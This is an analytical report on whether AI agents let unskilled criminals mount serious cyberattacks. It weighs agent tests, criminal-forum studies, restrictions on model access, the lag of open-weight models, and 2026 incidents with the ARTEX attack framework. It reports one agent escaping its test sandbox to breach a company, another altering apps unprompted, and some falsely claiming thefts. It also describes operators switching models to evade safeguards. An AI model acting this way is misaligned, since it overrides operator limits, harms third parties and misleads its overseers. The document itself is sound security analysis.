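The argument also depends on a person having to find the mistakes. Most chatbots wrote code and left the user to test it, but agents test their own work. In the RAND retest, the agent handled its own errors well enough that the researchers needed no security knowledge to help it. A beginner doesn't have to understand why a program crashed if the agent can find the cause and fix it.

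Other mistakes produce no error message. For example, an agent may continue after a security team has noticed it, or copy worthless files. In Irregular's tests, even GPT-6 Astra had barely improved at avoiding detection. An expert with experience of many company networks might recognise such mistakes, while a beginner would probably let the agent continue.

Agents can also keep trying an approach that isn't working. SC Media reports a comparison in which an agent spent an hour and about 500 actions looking for a vulnerability and failed to find one, while a human analyst got full access in about five minutes by another route. Tang and colleagues' puzzle writer saw agents repeat the same fruitless approach, much as the beginners had.

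A beginner who cannot redirect the agent may be able to pay for more attempts instead. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that models got further through simulated attacks when given more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. The models could fail repeatedly in these tests without consequences, but on a defended network each failure gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

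CSIS's argument is therefore much weaker for agents than for chatbots, at least on tasks where success can be checked automatically. It remains plausible for long attacks on companies with good security teams. Many small companies have no such team, so a beginner's inability to judge the risk of detection may not matter when attacking them.

### What criminals say on their forums

Criminals' discussions show less change than the agent tests suggest. Ben Collier's forum study, mentioned earlier in the account of the reaction to the letter, has since appeared with newer data as a paper, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched a collection of more than 100 million posts for discussions of AI. They found almost 98,000 relevant threads from ChatGPT's release to December 2025 and read about 3,200 closely. They then examined a further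 sample running to 10 July 2026.

People who could already program used AI much as other programmers do, to write routine code and fix errors. Beginners had less success, and forum members repeatedly said that users need to know how code works to ask for the right thing and notice what has broken. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability. The clearest criminal uses were in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, all of which were already heavily automated.

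Claude became widely popular on the forums from January 2026, but mostly for ordinary programming. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it without expertise. Many people announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that they could not make money from them. Better code would not solve that problem.

These findings also show why AI's benefit to an attacker depends on what they would otherwise use. Beginners on the forums could already get ready-made attack scripts, often free, and these tended to work better for them than anything they produced with AI. RAND's baseline was people working without AI on unfamiliar challenges. A criminal who would otherwise have copied a working script gains much less from an agent that can write one.

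Learning to hack is also a social activity. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers valued belonging to a community as much as the knowledge, and many disliked talking to a chatbot instead of people. This helps explain why a supposed AI tutor for criminals attracted more curiosity than regular use. The role of community may change if AI agents let people make money without learning anything.

Open forums give only a partial view. Hughes and colleagues could not see invitation-only groups, and people with profitable methods have good reason to keep them secret. The researchers reply that if AI were making a large difference, people would by now be selling tools and services based on it, as they did with earlier innovations. This argument is reasonable for 2025, but less convincing for agents that became capable of these attacks only a few months before the data end.

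Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) also found that most forum users just asked a model for malware, as if typing into a search engine. One skilled developer, however, planned the work carefully and used an AI agent to produce 88,000 lines of malware in under a week, when the plan had allowed 30 weeks for three teams. Check Point Research notes that such skilled developers leave few traces on open forums, so forum studies probably miss some of the largest gains from AI.

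### More help for novices, more attacks by experts

Even if novices gain most from AI, experts could still carry out most of the successful attacks. Suppose, for example, that an attack has five steps and fails if any step fails. Without AI, a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each step and an expert has a 90 per cent chance. AI helps both of them with four of the steps but not the fifth. Ten novices try once each, while one expert uses the time AI saves to make 20 attempts instead of 2.

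| Invented figures | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing each step without AI | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of passing each of the four assisted steps with AI | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of completing the attack without AI | 3% | 59% |
| Chance of completing the attack with AI | 33% | 83% |
| Total attempts without AI | 10 | 2 |
| Total attempts with AI | 10 | 20 |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.3 | 1.2 |
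| Expected successes with AI | 3.3 | 16.6 |

The novice's chance of success is now more than ten times what it was, while the expert's has risen by less than half. Yet the expert's share of all successful attacks has risen from 79 per cent to about 84 per cent. Novices are also carrying out far more successful attacks than before, so a company could reasonably worry about both groups. Investigators who looked only at the expert's share might conclude that AI had not helped novices at all.

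The fifth step holds the novices back, because half of those who reach it fail even with AI. If AI raised their chance at this step to 90 per cent as well, a novice would succeed 59 per cent of the time, as often as the expert did without AI. If the expert also had a 98 per cent chance at every step, the expert's share would be about 75 per cent.

The result depends even more on the number of attempts. If the expert still made only 2 attempts, their share of the successful attacks would fall to 34 per cent. They would need to make about 15 to keep it at 79 per cent. More novices would also lower the expert's share. If the expert made 20 attempts and AI led 51 novices rather than 10 to try, the novices would carry out slightly more than half of the successful attacks.

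Hack The Box's contest suggests that a tenfold increase may be too high an estimate for the expert. Its best AI teams were about four times as fast. At that rate, the expert would make 8 attempts instead of 2, which would reduce the expert's share to 67 per cent. But those teams were solving puzzles together under supervision. An expert who trusted several agents to work at the same time could make many more attempts, provided there were enough worthwhile victims and the expert could keep up with the ransom negotiations.

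## Who can obtain the capable models

In the invented example, the novices and the expert had the same AI, but real criminals may not have the same AI, because the companies that build the most capable models can decide who uses them. Kendall and Jarvis assumed that less-skilled people would get capable models. By mid-2026, such people could get models capable of attacking a small, weakly defended company. It was less clear that they could get models that wrote exploits as well as Mythos, because the models that criminals could download were still much worse at that.

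### Restricted release

Anthropic at first gave Mythos to about 40 companies. OpenAI had announced a similar plan in December 2025. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, the company was setting up a trusted-partner system so that only known groups could use its latest models for security work. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* adds that the system would give different customers different levels of capability. OpenAI's models' scores on one hacking test had risen from 27 to 76 per cent within a few months, and the company was preparing for each new model as if the model could write zero-day exploits against well-defended systems.

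A criminal cannot simply buy a place in such a scheme. The developer knows who its customers are, can watch what they ask for and can close their accounts. Someone could still steal a login or misuse an employer's access, but the developer has a fair chance of noticing because it has so few customers. The main drawback is that defenders outside the scheme, including most of the ordinary companies the ministers were writing to, cannot use the models either.

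Restricting one model does not keep its abilities rare for long. In April, Mythos became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack. By the summer, four publicly released closed-weight models (models whose files the developer keeps private) had also completed it, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The testers had switched off these models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions.

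### Public models with safeguards

Almost anyone can pay for a public model. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is available for $20 a month. Astra is one of the two models that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network. But AISI tested it without safeguards, so subscribers probably won't get the same help with an attack.

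Developers can see how people use these models and intervene. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes two of Anthropic's measures. When Anthropic's Fable model detects a cyber security query, a less capable model handles it instead. Anthropic also requires queries to be retained for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. But the firm found in its own testing that Fable's safeguards also interrupted routine work by legitimate security professionals, including work that would be no use to an attacker.

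Looser safeguards let more criminals get help from capable models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren's 2026 article in the online publication Lawfare, gives the example of a young man in Ethiopia who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. OALABS Research, which examined his files, concluded that the AI agent had supplied much of the technical skill he seemed to lack. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but he still got the help he wanted.

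Uren argues that criminal hacking and authorised security testing involve the same requests, so a developer cannot tell them apart without knowing what the user intends. He doesn't conclude that safeguards are useless. Both models were older than Fable, whose safeguards seem stricter. Still, the case supports the ministers' assumption about access, because a man with limited skill got capable models through ordinary public services.

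### Resold access

Criminals who have lost their accounts, or don't want to give their names, can buy access from someone else. The seller may have stolen the account or opened it with false details. In 2025 the NCSC forecast AI services for novices, which would be a more elaborate version of this trade.

Forkast mentions an accusation by Anthropic involving about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The dispute was over distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival's answers, so it is weak evidence of how many hackers buy access. But it suggests that an organised group can open many accounts before the model's developer stops it.

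An ordinary subscription costs little, so buyers of resold access are probably paying mostly for anonymity or for help getting around refusals. The developer still receives every request, though under the wrong name, and can close a shared account, which cuts off everyone using it. A criminal who depends on a reseller could therefore lose access in the middle of an attack.

### Open-weight models

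A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Open-weight models matter most for the ministers' assumption over the long term, because neither the developer nor a government can take the weights back once they are published.

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor every user, ban people who misuse the model, improve safeguards on copies already downloaded, or withdraw the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but users can often reverse that training easily.

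The leading open-weight models refused very little to begin with. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a network.

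The weights are free to download, but running a large model requires expensive hardware. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. For the smaller Kimi K2.5, Willison had suggested two computers costing $10,000 each. K3's files would not quite fit in the combined memory of three such computers. The cost would deter many beginners, though probably not a successful ransomware gang.

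Beginners can rent computing power instead. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated network attacks cost $46 at advertised prices with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same amount of use cost about $85 with the closed Opus models. A supplier may notice an attack and close the account, but the customer can run the same model through another supplier.

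### How far open models lag behind

In AISI's tests, models people can run on their own computers lagged behind those of the leading companies, although Schneier claimed they were just as good. In early June 2026, AISI's Andrew Strait said these open models might be only five to seven months behind, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. AISI then published measurements that put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on security tasks. It had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

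AISI measured the gap by finding an older closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. The last row of the table gives the gap calculated the same way for the later test of K3.

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short security tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short security tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
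| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 5 months |

AISI has less confidence in the network results because they come from fewer tests. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

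A lead of a few months is large because the models are improving quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks they can handle doubles every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

The gap was much wider for writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The Decoder gives 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. K3 never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

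K3 did better at attacking a network. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that K3 was substantially more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models, but had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges.

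Estimates of the gap in general ability, which don't measure hacking specifically, are somewhat smaller, and they differ on whether it is widening or narrowing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months in September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers were finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to train their models on American models' answers. But on 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 93 days behind.

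### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing its weights. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from both the text and the practice tasks used in training, but kept the general programming material.

K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version trained without Moonshot's precautions to limit hacking ability scored 90.5 per cent (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

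Without the precautions, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next. Removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one, at 19 per cent against 9.5, but it was still far better at hacking than the old model. This fits AISI's view that such skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming.

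Unlike the other safeguards, removing material from training leaves every downloaded copy with the same gap in its knowledge. Someone with enough skill and money might still fill the gap with further training.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This commits it to very little while closed models are ahead, since it could still release an open model that matches last month's best closed model. Moonshot may also have been considering its own government's position. The Indian Express reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities.

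### Whether restriction still buys time

AISI thinks the lag gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before criminals can download anything comparable. This works only if the lag is longer than it takes to find a flaw, write a fix and get customers to install it.

Four months is short by that standard. In the Exchange case that the NCSC and NCA described, roughly one email server in ten still lacked Microsoft's fix about four months after its release. If that is typical, a flaw fixed on the first day of a four-month lag would still be open on about one server in ten when the lag ended. A lag of seven or nine months would help more, but companies that never install updates would remain exposed however long it lasted.

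Defenders may also have less time than the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests, because criminals can use closed models too. If safeguards often fail, that time ends when a model of similar ability goes on public sale, which may be months before an open-weight model catches up.

Uren argues that open models have made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, and that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". If he means that restriction gains nothing, open models would have to trail restricted ones by a few weeks at most, too short a time for defenders to do much. His main example is Kimi 2.5, which came out about two months after Opus 4.5 and performed competitively on structured security tasks. But he acknowledges that it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the two tasks the ministers named. He also wrote that attackers could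 not simply ask open models to run completely automated campaigns. A month later, K3 completed The Last Ones once, which weakens that claim, although the simulated network had no defenders.

Uren is more persuasive when he says that "workaday hacking" no longer requires frontier models. This argument doesn't depend on how far open models lag behind frontier models, because once an open model is good enough to break into a certain kind of company, restricting better models does little to protect that company. He thinks the man in Ethiopia could have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on the user's own computer, though he cites no test of this. K3's results support the general point for small companies with weak defences, and the ministers were addressing many such companies.

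Restricting access to the models does more to help companies that install updates promptly, since they are protected partly by the difficulty of finding and exploiting zero-days. In July, the best closed models could write complete exploits for about half of the Chrome flaws, while the open model K3 could write none, so criminals who relied on open models still lacked an important capability. K3.1 Pro's jump from 33 to 81 per cent on Moonshot's own test suggests that they may have gained much of that capability by November, when Moonshot released the weights.

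## What attacks carried out with AI show

By December 2026, criminals and state-backed groups were both using AI agents to break into organisations, sometimes with hardly any human direction. These attacks support the ministers' argument that AI was taking over attackers' work, but most of that work was not the kind named in their letter. The agents usually got in through weak or leaked passwords or badly configured systems, methods that had never required rare expertise. Investigators have seldom established how skilled the people behind the attacks were.

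### Attacks from before the letter

GI-TOC, which researches organised crime, says FunkSec briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware group in 2024 despite apparently limited technical ability. Check Point found that AI had generated much of the group's code. But rankings of ransomware groups usually count the victims that groups name on their own websites, and Check Point also found that FunkSec had recycled data from older leaks. The case shows that AI could help inexperienced people start a ransomware operation, but it doesn't show that the operation was very successful.

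Anthropic described a similar case in its threat report of August 2025. Someone in the UK was selling ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, and seemed unable to build the harder parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. AI gave this seller expertise they lacked, but criminals could already buy or rent ransomware from many other sellers.

Amazon's security team reported a more worrying case in February 2026. Over about five weeks, a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited technical ability had used commercial AI services to break into networks' firewalls, the devices that control what traffic enters a network. The attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries by guessing weak passwords on login pages that could be reached from the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls' software. A beginner could have guessed passwords without AI,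 though probably not on so many devices. But the attacker also used AI to produce plans and tools for going further into the victims' networks, which is closer to the expertise the ministers had in mind. When a network was well defended, the attacker usually moved on to another.

The largest of these early cases probably involved someone more capable. According to Check Point (2026), the security company Gambit found that a single operator had compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, gaining access to tax records, patient files and electoral systems. The operator used one commercial AI system to carry out the intrusion and another to process the stolen data and generate the first system's next instructions. AI ran more than 5,000 commands.

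Someone who can connect two AI systems in this way and keep them working for two months is unlikely to be a beginner. Check Point thinks such an operation would previously have needed a skilled team. If that is right, the attack depended less on rare expertise because it took one capable person instead of several, which fits the letter's claim even if no novices were involved.

Anthropic's best-known case also fits the ministers' argument. In late 2025 the company reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack technology companies, financial institutions and other targets. People chose the targets. In the key phases after that, they did at most 20 minutes of work while Claude did several hours' worth, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*.

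Other criminals sold AI to people who could not have set it up themselves. Check Point describes EvilTokens, a product that writes phishing emails in the style of the person it imitates and searches thousands of inboxes for financial information. The buyer does not see how it works. In 2025 the NCSC had forecast that skilled criminals would package AI for novices. EvilTokens is a clear example, although it is a tool for fraud and does not take over company networks.

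None of these attackers needed Mythos, but most of them had to set up the AI themselves. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, traced one autonomous campaign to a man in Zhuhai, China. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, he had combined a permissive model with an open-source framework. Unit 42 considered the technical barrier to such operations low and falling. A developer lowered it further that summer by releasing a complete system for free.

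### ARTEX

Companies often pay specialists to break into their systems and report how they did it, a service called penetration testing. The software ARTEX uses AI agents to do this work. A developer called Autumn-27 published it free on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026.

According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), the operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in ordinary language. ARTEX divides the objective into smaller tasks and assigns them to agents, which use existing security tools and choose their next steps based on what they find. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

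ARTEX's rules require its agents to stay within the systems that the operator is allowed to test, but CERT-EU, the cyber security service for EU institutions, warned that the software does not technically enforce them. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a researcher was using ARTEX for test exercises when the agent left its isolated environment and broke into a sales application at the software company WorkOS. The agent got in without anyone choosing the victim or planning the attack, although WorkOS acknowledged that its own security had been poor.

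Criminals started using ARTEX within weeks. On 7 October CrowdStrike reported its use against a South Korean finance company, and the next day the developer withdrew the code, saying it was only for authorised testing. By then, people had made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub. As with an open-weight model, the developer could not control ARTEX once people had downloaded it.

The FBI issued a notice about ARTEX on 13 November. According to iAfrica (2026), the FBI judged that the software lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Few official statements about AI and cyberattacks in 2026 come closer to the claim that almost anyone can now mount a serious attack. The FBI also thought automation would let even small groups run several campaigns at the same time (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

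The FBI's judgement is about what ARTEX makes possible. The incidents iAfrica lists from the notice are weaker evidence about beginners, since two of the four involve Chinese groups linked to espionage and none involves a person investigators had identified as a novice. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote in November that ARTEX let "low-resourced criminals" carry out complex attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). But criminals with little money and few staff may still be skilled hackers.

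Nobody knows how many attackers use ARTEX. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet. About 650 of them sat in two blocks of identically configured machines, leaving roughly 815 that looked like separate installations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). About a tenth of the 1,465 also ran other software that Censys classes as a threat. Some of the rest may belong to legitimate testers, but the count would also miss any attacker who hid the control panel.

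### What the exposed installations recorded

Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left the entire database open. The databases contained the operators' instructions, the models they chose and the steps the agents took. These records are valuable because investigators normally see only what an attacker did to the victim's systems.

IT-Online reports that the operators mostly left the agents alone after setting a goal. One operator wanted Apple code-signing certificates, which let people distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store, and set ARTEX to attack ten unofficial services that held them. For about two weeks, the operator's messages were mainly questions such as "What's the progress?" The agents broke into the services, searched for the certificates and tested whether they worked. They exploited weak passwords, missing login checks and flaws that let them run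 their own code.

The agents took more than 300 certificates, but only three passed every check. Check Point estimated that the AI cost $700 to $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 per usable certificate.

Another operator pointed the agents at 13 websites that handle trade in accounts for Chinese mobile games. In about five days, they collected more than 190,000 logins for the game Honor of Kings, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). Some of the sites had kept the data in files that anyone could open online. About 3.3 per cent of a sample still worked, which would mean around 6,000 usable logins in the full set.

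The third campaign was the most ambitious but earned nothing. Its operator gave the agents 292 objectives connected with stealing cryptocurrency. In four days, they exchanged 400,791 messages, reported 230 security findings and got into several databases. One agent obtained credentials for a cryptocurrency service's apps and used them to alter the apps without anyone suggesting it, though someone later restored the original file. Some agents then reported that they had stolen cryptocurrency because the systems they contacted had replied with a success message, but the operator's wallet contained $0.

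The agents were much better at breaking in than at making money, which are separate jobs in the ransomware trade too. Someone with experience of cryptocurrency theft would probably have checked the wallet and changed the plan, but the operator seems to have been content to wait.

But the failed campaign also used far less AI than the certificate theft: 167.5 million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge for AI, compared with about 36 billion. At the same price per token, the four days of failed theft would have cost less than $10. At that cost, an operator can try many times and needs only one attempt to succeed.

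The operators in these records used little skill during the attacks, but they may have had more. Even an expert might leave an agent alone if it was doing well. The operators also had to install ARTEX and connect it to a model, which would stop some complete beginners. Check Point could read these ten databases only because their owners had failed to protect them, so the sample probably contains a larger share of careless people than ARTEX's users as a whole.

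The operators' choice of models is better evidence. They mostly used Chinese models, most often from the cheap DeepSeek Flash family. American models were set up on three of the ten installations. Check Point saw safeguards interfere only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator switched to Chinese models that refused less, so the safeguards didn't stop the attacks. These operators got into real companies with inexpensive models, which also supports Uren's view that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best ones.

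### The South Korean cases

CrowdStrike's October report described attacks on South Korean financial institutions. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that the attacker got into a loan enquiry service at one bank and a system for employees' phones at another. According to the FBI, about 67,000 people had their personal information taken. The attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model, but also ran Claude Code and Grok.

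CrowdStrike thought, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It learned much of this from prompts and session histories that the attacker had left in folders anyone on the internet could open. Censys later found that the folders had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike's report. Many competent hackers are careless about their own security, so this unprofessional mistake doesn't prove the attacker was a novice.

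In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, or about 13 for each suspect. According to iAfrica, the attackers stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. This is the strongest example so far of criminals using the software on a large scale, because investigators have suspects as well as computer records. Reports of the arrests do not describe the suspects' training or any earlier offences, so they could be beginners who gained new abilities from AI or experienced criminals who used it to work faster.

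### State-backed groups

Groups that were already skilled also adopted ARTEX. In late November, Microsoft named six groups using it, including two from North Korea and the Chinese group Salt Typhoon, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Salt Typhoon had spied on at least eight American telecoms companies long before ARTEX existed.

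CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, another group it links to China, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, most of them in government and defence. It confirmed that the attackers had done further work inside nine of those organisations' networks. Unlike the operators in Check Point's study, Vapor Panda had a person steering the agents at important decisions. The group presumably chose to use people who could tell when an agent was about to waste time or make a mistake.

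Attackers also used ARTEX against prominent targets. The European Commission had to shut down two staff applications, one for personnel records and one for medical expenses. TechRadar's *Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using ARTEX* reports thefts of data from the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies, in which ARTEX was apparently one of the attackers' tools. These cases show that ARTEX can help in attacks on important organisations, but nobody has publicly identified the attackers, so it is unclear what sort of people used it.

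### ConnectWise

In October 2026 attackers used ConnectWise, an American company whose software helps firms manage other companies' IT, to reach its customers. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state.

News reports disagreed on how many customers the group reached. Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 had used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants" (a tenant is one organisation's separate space in Microsoft's cloud). The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) points out that another outlet changed this to say the group had used ARTEX "to reach" them. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the FBI notice likewise says the attack "enabled access" to that many tenants. Microsoft's wording is safer to rely on because the company saw the sign-ins and also wrote that most of the group's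 targeting had failed.

The security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that a day later Huntress had seen sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, and that sign-ins had succeeded at more than 300 of them. That is a serious breach, though the number is much lower than 2,250.

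The fastest part of the attack achieved nothing, though much of the coverage stressed the attack's speed. Between 10 and 14 October, the group tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed more than 151,000 times, with a peak of 2,900 failures a minute. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw no successful login from this effort.

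The group got in using stolen credentials that belonged to ConnectWise's own applications, which customers had already authorised. It is unclear how the group stole them, and this is the most important gap in the public account because the credentials turned a failed attack on eight organisations into a successful one on hundreds. If an AI agent found them by itself, the case is strong evidence for the ministers' argument, but if an experienced spy obtained them and gave them to the agents, AI only did the repetitive part. Some of that part may not have needed AI either, since Huntress saw the attackers go through tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought it looked like "a script working from a target list".

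### Skilled and unskilled operators compared

The table includes the man in Ethiopia whose case came up earlier in connection with safeguards.

| Attack | Operator | What the AI did | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls, early 2026 | Limited skill | Planned attacks and wrote tools | Weak passwords | More than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries |
| Man in Ethiopia | Limited skill | Supplied much of the technical skill | – | At least 14 companies |
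| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | One person, probably capable | Ran over 5,000 commands and processed stolen data | – | Nine agencies |
| Apple certificates, October 2026 | Skill unknown | Nearly everything after the goal | Weak passwords, missing login checks, software flaws | Over 300 certificates, three usable |
| Cryptocurrency campaign, 2026 | Skill unknown | Nearly everything after the goal | Exposed databases, software flaws | $0 |
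| South Korean gang, 2026 | Seven suspects, skill unknown | Most of the attacks | – | Over 90 organisations |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | State-linked group | Most steps, with a person at key decisions | – | Over 200 targeted, at least nine entered |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | State-aligned group | Reconnaissance, password guessing and misuse of applications | Stolen application credentials | Over 2,250 tenants targeted, over 300 entered |

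People of limited skill broke into real organisations in two of these cases. Judging by beginners' complaints on criminal forums, one would expect fewer such break-ins, but beginners who succeeded may have had less reason to complain, or to post at all.

But neither case is comparable to the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover or Transport for London. The firewall attacker gained access to a great many networks and then gave up on the better-defended ones. The operators with proven expertise chose harder targets, such as government and defence bodies, and reached some of them. The comparison is rough because a firewall in a small office and a government agency each count as one, and nobody has published the losses from most of these attacks.

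Most of the 832 banned users in Anthropic's study wanted help preparing for attacks, but ARTEX's agents carried out attacks themselves. In one case Microsoft described, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for leaked credentials to stealing data with them. Google's threat researchers nevertheless called the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective.

Speed may make stealth, one of the scarcer skills, less important. The attackers at Jaguar Land Rover stayed hidden for weeks, whereas ARTEX makes no attempt to hide, and its bursts of requests are obvious in a company's logs. The NCSC wrote that such tools "trade stealth for speed", and warned that later ones might be built to be stealthier. The FBI found that some intrusions went from first targeting to high-level access in under three hours. Attackers who finish before anyone can respond do not need to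 hide, but this works only if nobody is watching the logs at the time, or if those who are watching cannot act quickly.

### The weaknesses attackers used

On 24 November the NCSC published guidance on attacks by ARTEX and similar tools. It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and some had disrupted services or let attackers into systems. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that the attackers relied on weak, default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems, and poorly protected interfaces through which programs exchange data, rather than on new software flaws or known ones that victims had failed to patch.

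O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that the NCSC thought the change was in how quickly, persistently and cheaply attackers could work. Many attackers combined the tools with cheap open models or bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers. An attacker could now find a mistake within minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

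Kendall and Jarvis stressed software flaws and exploits in their letter. Seven months later, the government's own cyber security agency described a wave of AI attacks in which nobody needed to write an exploit. The attacks fit the advice at the end of the letter, about weak passwords and other simple weaknesses, much better than they fit its central argument.

The letter was right about more than this suggests, though. Trying passwords is easy, but finding which of a company's forgotten systems lacks a login check takes time and some training. The FBI thought ARTEX was particularly good at this because it examined supplier portals, old services and staff applications that get less attention than a company's main website. These mistakes are often unique to one organisation, so they aren't on any public list of known flaws, and a human tester would have to look for them one system at a time.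 A competent tester with enough time would still have found most of the weaknesses that ARTEX found.

The NCSC's description also doesn't fit every attack. In Check Point's study, agents found and exploited flaws that let them run their own code on a victim's server. Check Point had reported in the spring that attackers were turning newly published flaws into working exploits within hours, which had once taken weeks. If AI is the reason, that is direct evidence for the letter's point about exploits. But Check Point did not say who wrote these exploits or how much of the work AI did, and skilled people could already write such exploits within days.

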